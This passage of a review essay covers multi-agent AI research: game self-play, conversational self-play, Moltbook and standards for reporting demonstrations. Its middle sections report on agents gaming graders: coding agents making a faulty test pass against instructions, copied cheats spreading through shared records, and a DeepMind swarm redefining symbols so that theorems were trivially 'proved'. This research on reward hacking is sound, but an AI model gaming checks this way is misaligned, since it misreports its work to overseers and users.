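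Transfer between games could also fail. In Pig Dice, a game of chance, a model trained only on the trading game won 1.1% of its games against models trained on the other two games. It won 98.6% against Gemini, so testing it against only one opponent would have been very misleading.

*GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) added a comparison with training that involves no games. A larger model played SPIRAL's three games against itself, and smaller models learned from its written reasoning. Other copies of the smaller models learned from the same amount of the larger model's written reasoning on ordinary problems. On 13 tests, Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 45.5 to 60.6 with the games and to 60.8 with the ordinary problems. Mistral-Nemo, a model from another developer, rose from 43.1 to 53.7 with the ordinary problems but fell to 42.7 with the games. Self-play on the three games afterwards added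 0.2 to 1.9 points across four models.

This suggests that games aren't especially good for teaching reasoning, at least when there are only three of them, though it isn't a reproduction of SPIRAL, which used no larger model as a teacher. When Li and colleagues increased the variety of games while holding the amount of text fixed, the average for Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 59.1 with four families of games to 63.5 with 23. One possible reason, noted in *Stratagem* (2026), is that a reward for winning reinforces rules that are useful only in one game, such as "King beats Queen", just as much as it reinforces general reasoning.

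Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MARSHAL*, added a cooperative game, a small version of Hanabi, and tested the trained model in groups as well as alone. The average score over seven tests rose from 72.45 to 75.96 in a debate system, where copies of the model argue about a question, and from 79.14 to 82.15 in a cooperative system. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the trained model scored higher in debate (45.45, up from 37.88) but lower alone (34.85, down from 39.39).

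These results are weak evidence that the model learned something useful only when working with other agents, because the tests are small. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, so the gain is 15 questions and the loss is nine. The ten-point gain on a mathematics test that the abstract highlights is three questions out of 30.

A control with fixed opponents gives stronger evidence that self-play matters. The model that learned tic-tac-toe against a fixed expert became better at tic-tac-toe than the self-play model (88.00 versus 75.30 when moving first) but worse at Connect Four (20.35 versus 30.65). The model that learned Kuhn poker against a fixed expert scored zero in a more complex poker game and in every game outside poker. Yuan and colleagues call this overfitting, but a score of exactly zero may also mean that the model no longer produced valid moves.

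### Self-play in conversation

In *One Model, All Roles* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a single model plays every participant in a conversation. Most of the scenes involve two people with opposed goals, such as a buyer and a seller haggling over a car. Because conversation has no rules that determine who won, GPT-5 grades each participant at the end on seven criteria, including whether it reached its goal, was believable and kept its secret. The sum of these grades is the participant's reward.

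In 100 conversations between the trained model and the original, the trained model received better grades. It also improved on qualities that the reward did not include, such as empathy and willingness to compromise. Jiang and colleagues describe these as emergent.

That description is hard to test here. The researchers fine-tuned the model on examples before self-play began, so comparing the final model with the original can't separate the effects of the two stages. GPT-5 also supplied the training reward and the final grades. A model that had only learned what GPT-5 scores highly would do well on both, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the model sometimes exploited the reward. Grades from humans or a different AI model would have made the result more convincing.

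### How cheating spreads without any training

The most thorough experiments on agents with fixed weights are in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), which reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed that test. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy particular tests and required agents to report a task that could not be completed. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway. In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, which usually showed whether each submission had been accepted or rejected.

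Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this difference to a sentence in the team's instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, rather than to being in a team. Lone agents given this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and no such sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

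After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% of agents that had seen only honest work. Copying may not explain the whole difference, because the record came from live teammates and some problems may be easier to cheat on. Teams working on those problems would have both more cheats in the record and more new cheaters, even if no agent copied another.

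Vaid dealt with this by planting the same cheat in the record and changing one feature at a time, with the same problems in every condition:

| Change | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Cheat labelled accepted | 96% |
| Same, plus a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| Cheat labelled accepted, in another experiment | 81 of 84 |
| Same, without the labels | 74 of 84 |
| Same, without the sentence on how acceptance works | 68 of 84 |

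In another experiment, an AI reviewer read live submissions and rejected 171 of the 172 that cheated. Of the agents that then saw those cheating submissions, 34% cheated.

Approval makes copying more likely, but agents also copy cheats that were rejected. This may be partly because the record contains working code for a test that honest code can't pass. However, knowing a method was not enough to make most agents cheat. When lone agents saw a working cheat as an anonymous snippet, the number that cheated rose only from 4 to 12 of 60, and telling them that an accepted teammate had written it made no difference. Agents were also much more likely to copy cheats written by other agents than ones written by the experimenters (48 of 84 against 11 of 84). Vaid's explanation that agents treat acceptance as permission fits the label experiments well, but it doesn't fit all of these details.

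Agents kept the habit of cheating until the conversation ended. Those that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem with an empty record in 70% of cases, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32% respectively, as expected if the change was in $c_t$ and not in the weights.

For the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so how far cheating spreads seems to depend heavily on the task.

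Warnings from a teammate in the team chat helped if they came before a cheat was labelled as accepted in the record. After a warning, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, while 82% copied one already labelled as accepted.

Vaid fixed the sample size, main outcome and analysis of each experiment in advance, which rules out picking the most striking comparison afterwards. But the total of 20,111 overstates how varied the agents were, because it counts an agent again in every round, and one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, accounts for 16,129 of it. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test.

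Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases and never copied the cheat. The exact 95% confidence interval for its cheating rate therefore runs from 0 to about 4%. This result may not hold for related models or other settings, since Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, whom Vaid cites, found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

### One swarm, 27 minutes

In a 2026 DeepMind experiment, 100 agents worked together on 71 open mathematical problems. According to Import AI (2026), they had correctly solved 37 when one of them found a flaw in the automatic grader, and within 27 minutes the group had "solved" the other 34. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* explains that an agent could make a theorem trivially true by redefining its symbols. The system added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents came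 across the trick.

In one respect this is better evidence than most of Vaid's experiments, because nobody planted the first cheat. It shows that cheating can start and spread in a working research group of agents. But there was no comparison group with the same grader but without a shared library, so we don't know how many agents would have found the flaw on their own, or whether it mattered that the library contained accepted proofs. Vaid answered questions of this kind for programming tasks by comparing agents that differed only in what they saw.

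### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026 and was far less controlled than either experiment. Its agents appeared to discuss their own consciousness, start a religion called Crustafarianism and write manifestos against humanity. People around the world shared screenshots as evidence of what AI agents do when left to themselves.

People influenced what the agents on Moltbook posted. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes how owners write configuration files that determine an agent's beliefs, style and topics. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) cites outside investigators who found that about 17,000 human accounts operated the site's claimed 1.5 million agents, and that a security hole allowed people to post as any agent.

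Li tried to measure how much of the activity on the site was directed by people. Agents typically ran on a timer that activated them every few hours, so regular posting suggests that an agent was running by itself, and irregular posting suggests that a person was involved. Li measured irregularity as the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts, divided by the mean gap. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li classified the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that scored above 1 as human-influenced. The rest were unclear.

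These percentages are rough at best. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, found that Moltbook changed the timer for agents' checks from every four hours to every 30 minutes on February 5, in the middle of Li's two-week study period. An agent that posted at every check, for five days on the old timer and five on the new one, would score about 1.24 and count as human-influenced even if no human had intervened.

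Li used a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents, as a natural experiment. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the accounts that posted were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall. Li concludes that people came back first. But Li also reports an unusually high share of regular accounts over the first few days and attributes it to timer-driven agents coming back before people did, which contradicts the first conclusion.

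Li traced six viral themes to the first account that posted about each, and none of those accounts was clearly autonomous. The phrase "my human", which many readers found touching, appeared in the instructions that the site gave to every agent. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments Li first collected. They posted nearly all of these on one day, often seconds apart on the same post.

Almost every linked account on X (formerly Twitter) controlled only one agent, and Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude from this that there were no bot farms. But one person can open many X accounts, and 71% of the linked ones had neither a picture nor a description, so the agents didn't necessarily have different owners.

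The study's best evidence is about how the prompt affects agents. It compares activity before and after six changes to Moltbook's instructions and rules. When the site capped what new agents could do on their first day, activity fell by 88%. Agents ignored general advice, such as to upvote good posts, until it became a step in the checklist they ran automatically. Agents also had little conversation with each other: 91.4% of authors never returned to their own threads, and only 3.3% of the links between agents went both ways.

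*MoltNet* (2026) reports more social behaviour. Agents reportedly posted more after receiving many upvotes, objected when others broke a community's norms, and got into more conflict in threads that began with hostile posts. These patterns may be real, but the study only observed Moltbook and can't rule out other causes. Owners could have noticed a popular post and asked for more, and a topic that attracts one hostile comment may attract others anyway. While Moltbook provides good evidence that instructions shape what agents do, it is a poor guide to what they would do without people.

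### Identical agents, different results

One recorded run can mislead even when no people are involved and the prompt stays the same. In *Credit-Budgeted ICPC-Style Coding*, Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2026) set up a programming contest in which agents have 12 problems and a fixed budget of credits. Everything an agent writes or tests costs credits, and harder problems earn more points.

Two identical copies of Gemini-2.5-pro, a 2025 model, competed against each other in nine matches. The 18 scores varied widely, and the matches rarely ended in a tie. In one match, one copy worked its way up from the easy problems while the other got stuck on hard ones and clearly lost. Anyone who saw only that match and thought the agents were different models would have concluded that one was much better.

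Zhou and colleagues found that results depended strongly on the first problem an agent tried. An early success left it with points and most of its budget, while an early failure used up credits and was often followed by overly cautious choices. The researchers did not assign the first problem at random, so this explanation is plausible but still needs testing.

Comparisons between different models have the same difficulty. In the main contest, Gemini-2.5-pro's scores ranged from 4 to 19 and GPT-5-Codex's from 3 to 29, partly because some of the four problem sets were harder than others. Gemini ranked higher in 70% of the runs, or 14 of 20, with five runs on each set. The exact 95% confidence interval is about 46% to 88%, so twenty runs were not quite enough to rule out that the two models were equally likely to win.

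## Standards for judging and reporting demonstrations

In the programming contest between identical copies of Gemini, a single match could make one copy look much better than the other. Visitors to a conference demonstration often see less than one full match, so the organisers' requirements for accepting a demonstration matter a great deal.

### What demonstration tracks require

AAMAS, a yearly conference on autonomous agents and multi-agent systems, has a separate track for demonstrations. Under the 2026 rules in AAMAS's *Demonstrations*, researchers had to submit two pages describing the system, a page of references, a page of technical requirements and a video of at most five minutes. A committee then judged

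- relevance to the conference;
- novelty, significance and potential impact in the intended field of use;
- quality and clarity of the paper and the video;
- ability to engage an audience.

These criteria do not include repeated runs or released code. AAMAS's 2024 *Call for Demos* still included technical quality and system maturity among its criteria.

The table compares the AAMAS demonstration track with similar tracks at three other conferences: AAAI, a general AI conference (its 2027 rules are in AAAI, 2026); ACM IVA, a conference on virtual characters (*Call for Demos*); and ACM CAIS, a new conference on AI agents (*Call for System Demonstrations*).

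| Conference | Description of the system | Video | Measurements | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAMAS 2026 | 2 pages | Up to 5 minutes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| AAAI 2027 | 2 pages | Up to 5 minutes, or slides | Not mentioned | Encouraged |
| ACM IVA 2026 | 2 pages | 3–5 minutes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| ACM CAIS 2026 | 4 pages | 3–5 minutes, showing the system from start to finish | Expected | Live version, notebook or installable package strongly encouraged |

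The ACM CAIS call is the strictest of the four. Its reviewers look for evidence that the system works as described, such as the share of tasks an agent completes or how well it recovers from errors. But a success rate can come from many attempts by one trained system, and none of the four calls mentions repeated training runs.

There is a good case for light rules, because demonstration tracks exist to show working systems early, while other people can still influence them. AAAI's organisers want to encourage discussion by presenting prototypes as well as finished systems, and ACM IVA's organisers hope that demonstrations will inspire others to replicate or extend the work. The chairs of the ACM CAIS (2026) demonstration track wrote in their February announcement that people who build AI systems had no single place to meet and share their findings. If students had to finish ten training runs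 before showing anything, many prototypes would arrive late or never.

A live session also has one advantage over a paper, which is that visitors can ask for another attempt or try something odd, and the developers cannot choose what visitors try. This advantage is lost if the equipment fails and visitors watch a recording, one of the backups AAAI suggests.

A demonstration can mislead when people later cite it as if it had passed a stricter review. Reviewers of ordinary AAMAS papers consider soundness and reproducibility, according to the conference's *Submission Instructions*. AAMAS also publishes accepted demonstration papers in its proceedings, so a reader who sees only the conference's name may not know which review a paper went through. CraftUtopia, a group of language-model agents that build together in the video game Minecraft, won the prize for best demonstration in 2026, according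 to AAMAS's *Best Demonstration Award*. The prize suggests that the committee liked the demonstration, but it doesn't show how often the agents finish a building.

Even when reporting rules are light, a two-page paper has room for a sentence on reliability, such as "we trained the agents four times, and three of the four teams learned to do this".

### Checklists for research papers

All authors of ordinary papers at AAAI's 2027 meeting must complete a reproducibility checklist, while authors of demonstrations are explicitly exempt. The 2023 edition, AAAI's *Reproducibility Checklist*, has questions on

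- the number of runs behind each result;
- whether the analysis includes variation or confidence as well as averages;
- how the authors set the random seeds;
- how many values of each training setting they tried, and how they chose the final ones.

Organisers of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, reject papers before review if they lack a completed checklist. Authors answer each question with "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and justify the answer in a sentence or two. Under the 2026 rules in the NeurIPS paper template, they should explain which source of variation their error bars capture. They should also report how much computation each experiment used and disclose whether the whole project used more than the reported experiments, for instance because some experiments failed. Answering that question would reveal computation that the headline figures for OpenAI's Rerun and for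 Ataraxos leave out.

Reviewers at IJCAI, a general AI conference, rate a paper's reproducibility as convincing, credible or irreproducible. For the top rating, authors should make code and data available or give a good reason for not doing so. However, IJCAI's *Reproducibility* rules forbid reviewers from using missing code as a key reason for rejection.

These checklists require authors to disclose what they did, but they set no minimum standard. A researcher who trained only one team can truthfully answer that the paper states the number of runs. At NeurIPS, authors may answer "no" to the question about error bars if producing them would have taken too much computation. This leniency is reasonable because a strict minimum would have excluded OpenAI Five, and readers who know there was only one run can judge the result accordingly. More surprisingly, at least for demonstrations, neither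 the AAAI nor the NeurIPS checklist has a question about how authors selected their video clips.

### What a badge certifies

Checklists rely on the authors' own answers. ACM, a professional society that publishes much computing research, also has a system of badges for papers whose code and data somebody else has examined. Its reasoning, in ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020), is that a result is not fully established until others can reproduce it independently. In this system an "artifact" is anything the authors supply with the paper, such as code, data or trained agents. The main badges are:

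- Artifacts Available: the authors have put the material in a public archive.
- Artifacts Evaluated – Functional: the material is complete and documented, and it runs.
- Results Reproduced: another team obtained the main results using the authors' material.
- Results Replicated: another team obtained them using material that it developed independently.

The third badge is for re-running a system and the fourth is for rebuilding it. ACM swapped the two badges' names in 2020 (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*, 2020) but left older badges unchanged, so "Results Replicated" on a paper from 2019 means that somebody re-ran the paper's original code.

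*Badges*, sysartifacts' guide for computer-systems conferences, says that authors seeking the third badge should list the exact commands that reproduce each claim and estimate the time and storage needed. The scripts must produce the right number and be clear enough for others to check that they test the claim. Conferences often leave this check until late in the review process. According to the *Call for Artifacts* for SPLASH, a 2026 programming conference, authors could submit artifacts only after reviewers had accepted their paper or requested minor revisions.

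The badge system suits multi-agent learning rather poorly. According to cTuning's instructions for reviewers, not every artifact can receive the third badge, because repeating the training of a deep-learning model can take weeks or even months. A reviewer could instead download the trained agents and replay their matches in hours. That would check the agents' score, but not whether the training method produces such agents again.

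The usual tolerance for numerical differences is also unsuitable for multi-agent reinforcement learning. Guidelines on secartifacts, a site for security and privacy conferences, suggest counting a result as reproduced if it is within 5% of the published figure. Two runs of the same multi-agent algorithm can easily differ by more than that when only the random seed changes. Comparing a new run with the spread of the original runs would make more sense, but this is possible only if all the original runs were published.

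### A protocol for cooperative agents

Gorsane and colleagues went further than disclosure. After finding that published scores for one algorithm varied widely, they proposed default numbers that every comparison of cooperative agents could use:

1. Train each algorithm ten times on every task in a fixed set. Off-policy methods such as QMIX, which can reuse old experience, get 2 million steps per run. On-policy methods such as PPO, which need fresh experience, get 20 million.
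2. After every 10,000 steps, play 32 evaluation episodes and record the average return.
3. Take the best joint policy found during training and play 320 new episodes with it.
4. Rescale the result to between 0 and 1, so that tasks with different scoring can go into one average.
5. Summarise all runs and tasks by the interquartile mean, with a 95% bootstrap interval.

The evaluation interval, the 32 episodes and the 2 million steps are the most common choices in the papers that Gorsane and colleagues examined. They acknowledge that recent studies train for much longer, but they wanted a standard that small groups could meet. They also recommend that benchmark designers fix a compulsory set of tasks, so that researchers can't pick the maps that suit their method. Older methods should get the same computing budget for tuning as the new one.

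The 320 new episodes in step 3 matter because luck partly determines which of the 200 evaluations scores best. Playing again with the same policy removes most of that luck. The score still describes the peak of training, though, so it doesn't fall if a team plays well halfway through and then collapses.

For step 4, if an algorithm's return on task $t$ is $G_t^a$, the rescaled score is

$$\frac{G_t^a - \min(G_t)}{\max(G_t) - \min(G_t)},$$

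where the minimum and maximum cover all the algorithms in the comparison. Suppose three algorithms have returns of 10, 15 and 20. The middle one scores 0.5. If somebody adds a fourth algorithm with a return of 40, the middle one drops to 0.17, although its agents play exactly as before. Rescaled scores are therefore useful within one study but not between studies with different competitors. A score of 0 also means only "worst in this comparison", so authors should define failure in the task's own terms, such as winning no battles.

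Following the protocol on 14 StarCraft maps takes 140 training runs per algorithm, ten per map. Ten runs are feasible for small tasks but not for the largest demonstrations. One AlphaStar league cost an estimated $3.2 million, so ten would cost $32 million. Cost is a weaker reason to skip repeated runs for newer systems, since ten training runs of Ataraxos would cost less than $80,000.

The protocol covers only agents that share a reward, as Gorsane and colleagues point out. A protocol for competing agents would also need a test of exploitability, and one for agents that will work with partners they did not train with would need a cross-play test.

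### What the interquartile mean leaves out

The interquartile mean is the average of the middle half of the scores. For $n$ scores in ascending order, where $n$ is a multiple of four, it is

$$\mathrm{IQM} = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=n/4+1}^{3n/4} x_{(i)}.$$

Suppose eight runs score 0, 0.1, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0. The ordinary mean is 5.5/8 ≈ 0.69. The interquartile mean leaves out the two lowest and two highest scores, which gives (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.9 + 0.9)/4 = 0.85.

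Gorsane and colleagues recommend this measure, following earlier work on single agents, because a few extreme runs can dominate the mean, while the median varies more from sample to sample. That is a sensible reason to use it for comparing two algorithms. In this example, 0.85 also fairly describes a typical run.

But two of the eight runs failed, and the interquartile mean does not reflect this. If those two had scored 0.8 instead, the interquartile mean would still be 0.85, while the ordinary mean would rise to 0.88. Authors should therefore also report the failure rate, which here is 2 in 8, or 25%, with an exact 95% interval from about 3% to 65%. Someone who can train only one team would care more about the failure rate than about the interquartile mean.

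Judged by their point estimates alone, the two methods look equally good, but their bootstrap intervals are clearly different. To compute an interval, we draw eight scores at random from the eight observed ones, allowing repeats, and take the interquartile mean of the draw. We repeat this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. With the two failures, the interval runs from about 0.30 to 0.95, because some draws contain five or more failed runs. Without them, it runs from 0.80 to 0.95.

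With several tasks, an algorithm can fail one completely and still get an excellent score with a narrow interval. The protocol uses a stratified bootstrap, which draws separately from each task's runs. For example, an algorithm might fail completely in all ten runs of one task and succeed in all forty runs of four others. The interquartile mean drops the lowest quarter of the 50 scores, which includes all ten failures. Every bootstrap sample also contains exactly ten failures, so the mean drops them there too.

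The protocol addresses this if authors follow all of it. Gorsane and colleagues also ask for a table of results for each task, the raw data, and a performance profile, which is a curve showing the share of runs that score above each threshold. In the example with eight runs, the curve would show that only 75% score above 0.5.

### Measuring how a team coordinates

All these statistics summarise how much reward a team collects. In the task-allocation testbed STAT, Cardei and colleagues also measured how agents divided up the work. Whenever agents choose tasks, let $n(j)$ be the number that pick task $j$. Then

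- assignment conflicts are the number of tasks with $n(j) > 1$;
- forced idleness is the number of agents that lose a clash and have to wait for a step, which is the sum of $n(j) - 1$ over all chosen tasks;
- assignment diversity, a measure of the division of labour, is the number of different tasks that agents end up with.

If five agents pick tasks A, A, A, B and C, there is one conflict, two agents wait, and the team starts three tasks. If they pick A, A, B, B and C, there are two conflicts, but the other two counts stay the same. The number of conflicts therefore measures how often choices clash, while forced idleness, the number of agents waiting, measures how much work the team loses. Agents waiting and tasks started always add up to the number of agents choosing, so they are not separate evidence about a single decision.

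Cardei and colleagues compared pairs of training methods in nine versions of STAT, with five seeds per method. In 121 of 276 comparisons, the two methods' average returns were within 1% of each other. Among those 121 pairs, one method had at least twice as many conflicts as the other in 31 cases and at least twice as much forced idleness in 38. Nine pairs differed by a factor of five or more in at least one measure. These counts are only a rough guide to how common such differences are, because each method appears in many pairs and a ratio can be large when both numbers are tiny.

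The two-agent foraging game is a clearer case. Teams trained with MAPPO and independent Q-learners had nearly equal average returns (0.984 and 0.994), but the independent learners made 65% fewer failed attempts to collect an item and collected items 16% faster. The return probably barely reflects these differences because an item is worth the same after one attempt as after three. They could matter a great deal for real robots, which run on batteries and have deadlines.

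A low number of clashes can also be a bad sign. In a simulated warehouse with four robots, MAPPO teams almost never blocked each other. Their rate of cancelled movements was 0.0016, compared with 0.0227 for independently trained PPO agents. However, the MAPPO teams made only 0.12 deliveries per episode, while the independent agents made 2.7. The MAPPO robots rarely clashed mainly because they were getting so little done. Reports that include process measures should therefore also include a measure of output.

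Cardei and colleagues also tested whether the clashes in STAT arose because nothing in the reward discouraged them. They retrained three methods with a penalty of 1 for every agent that lost a clash. The conflict rate fell by 22.4%, 11.7% and 3.8%, while the return, calculated without the penalty, changed by less than 0.4% for each method. The most conflict-prone method still had about three times the conflict rate of the least conflict-prone.

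Fewer clashes may leave the return unchanged, which suggests that clashes matter little. That is largely true in STAT, where an agent that loses a clash wastes one step, worth 1 point, while finishing a task early earns 30 points or more. Whether clashes matter elsewhere depends on how harmful a wasted step is there, which is a reason to report clashes separately from the return and let users decide.

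Researchers still have to choose which process measures to use, and Cardei and colleagues have no automatic way to choose them. A team that tries 20 measures and reports only the two that favour its method has the same problem as one that picks favourable maps. Fixing the measures before the experiment, as Vaid did with the main outcomes of the cheating experiments, would prevent this.

### Matching the evidence to the claim

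How a team selects clips for a demonstration can matter as much as the statistics it reports. If a striking manoeuvre occurs in one episode out of 50, a team that records 200 episodes has a 98% chance of capturing it, and viewers can't tell from the clip that it doesn't happen every time. Publishing a few randomly chosen episodes alongside the highlights would solve most of this problem with almost no extra work.

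Human help includes direct control by a person, hand-written rules (such as those that bought items for OpenAI Five), recordings of people for the agents to imitate, and the prompts that steer language-model agents. The table gives the minimum evidence needed to support each of the four claims, and what researchers should report with it.

| Claim | Least evidence | Report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence: it can happen | One complete recording, with the reward function and the rules of the environment | How many runs and episodes there were, how the clip was chosen, and all human help |
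| Reliability: it happens regularly | Successes and failures across all training runs, with an exact interval | Failed and abandoned runs, and the computation for one run and for the whole project |
| Generality: it holds elsewhere | Tests with opponents, partners or settings that were absent from training, preferably chosen by somebody else | Every restriction on the game, the environment or the hardware |
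| Explanation: we know why | Retraining with only the suspected cause changed, over several seeds per condition | Process measures fixed in advance, and anything else that differed between conditions |
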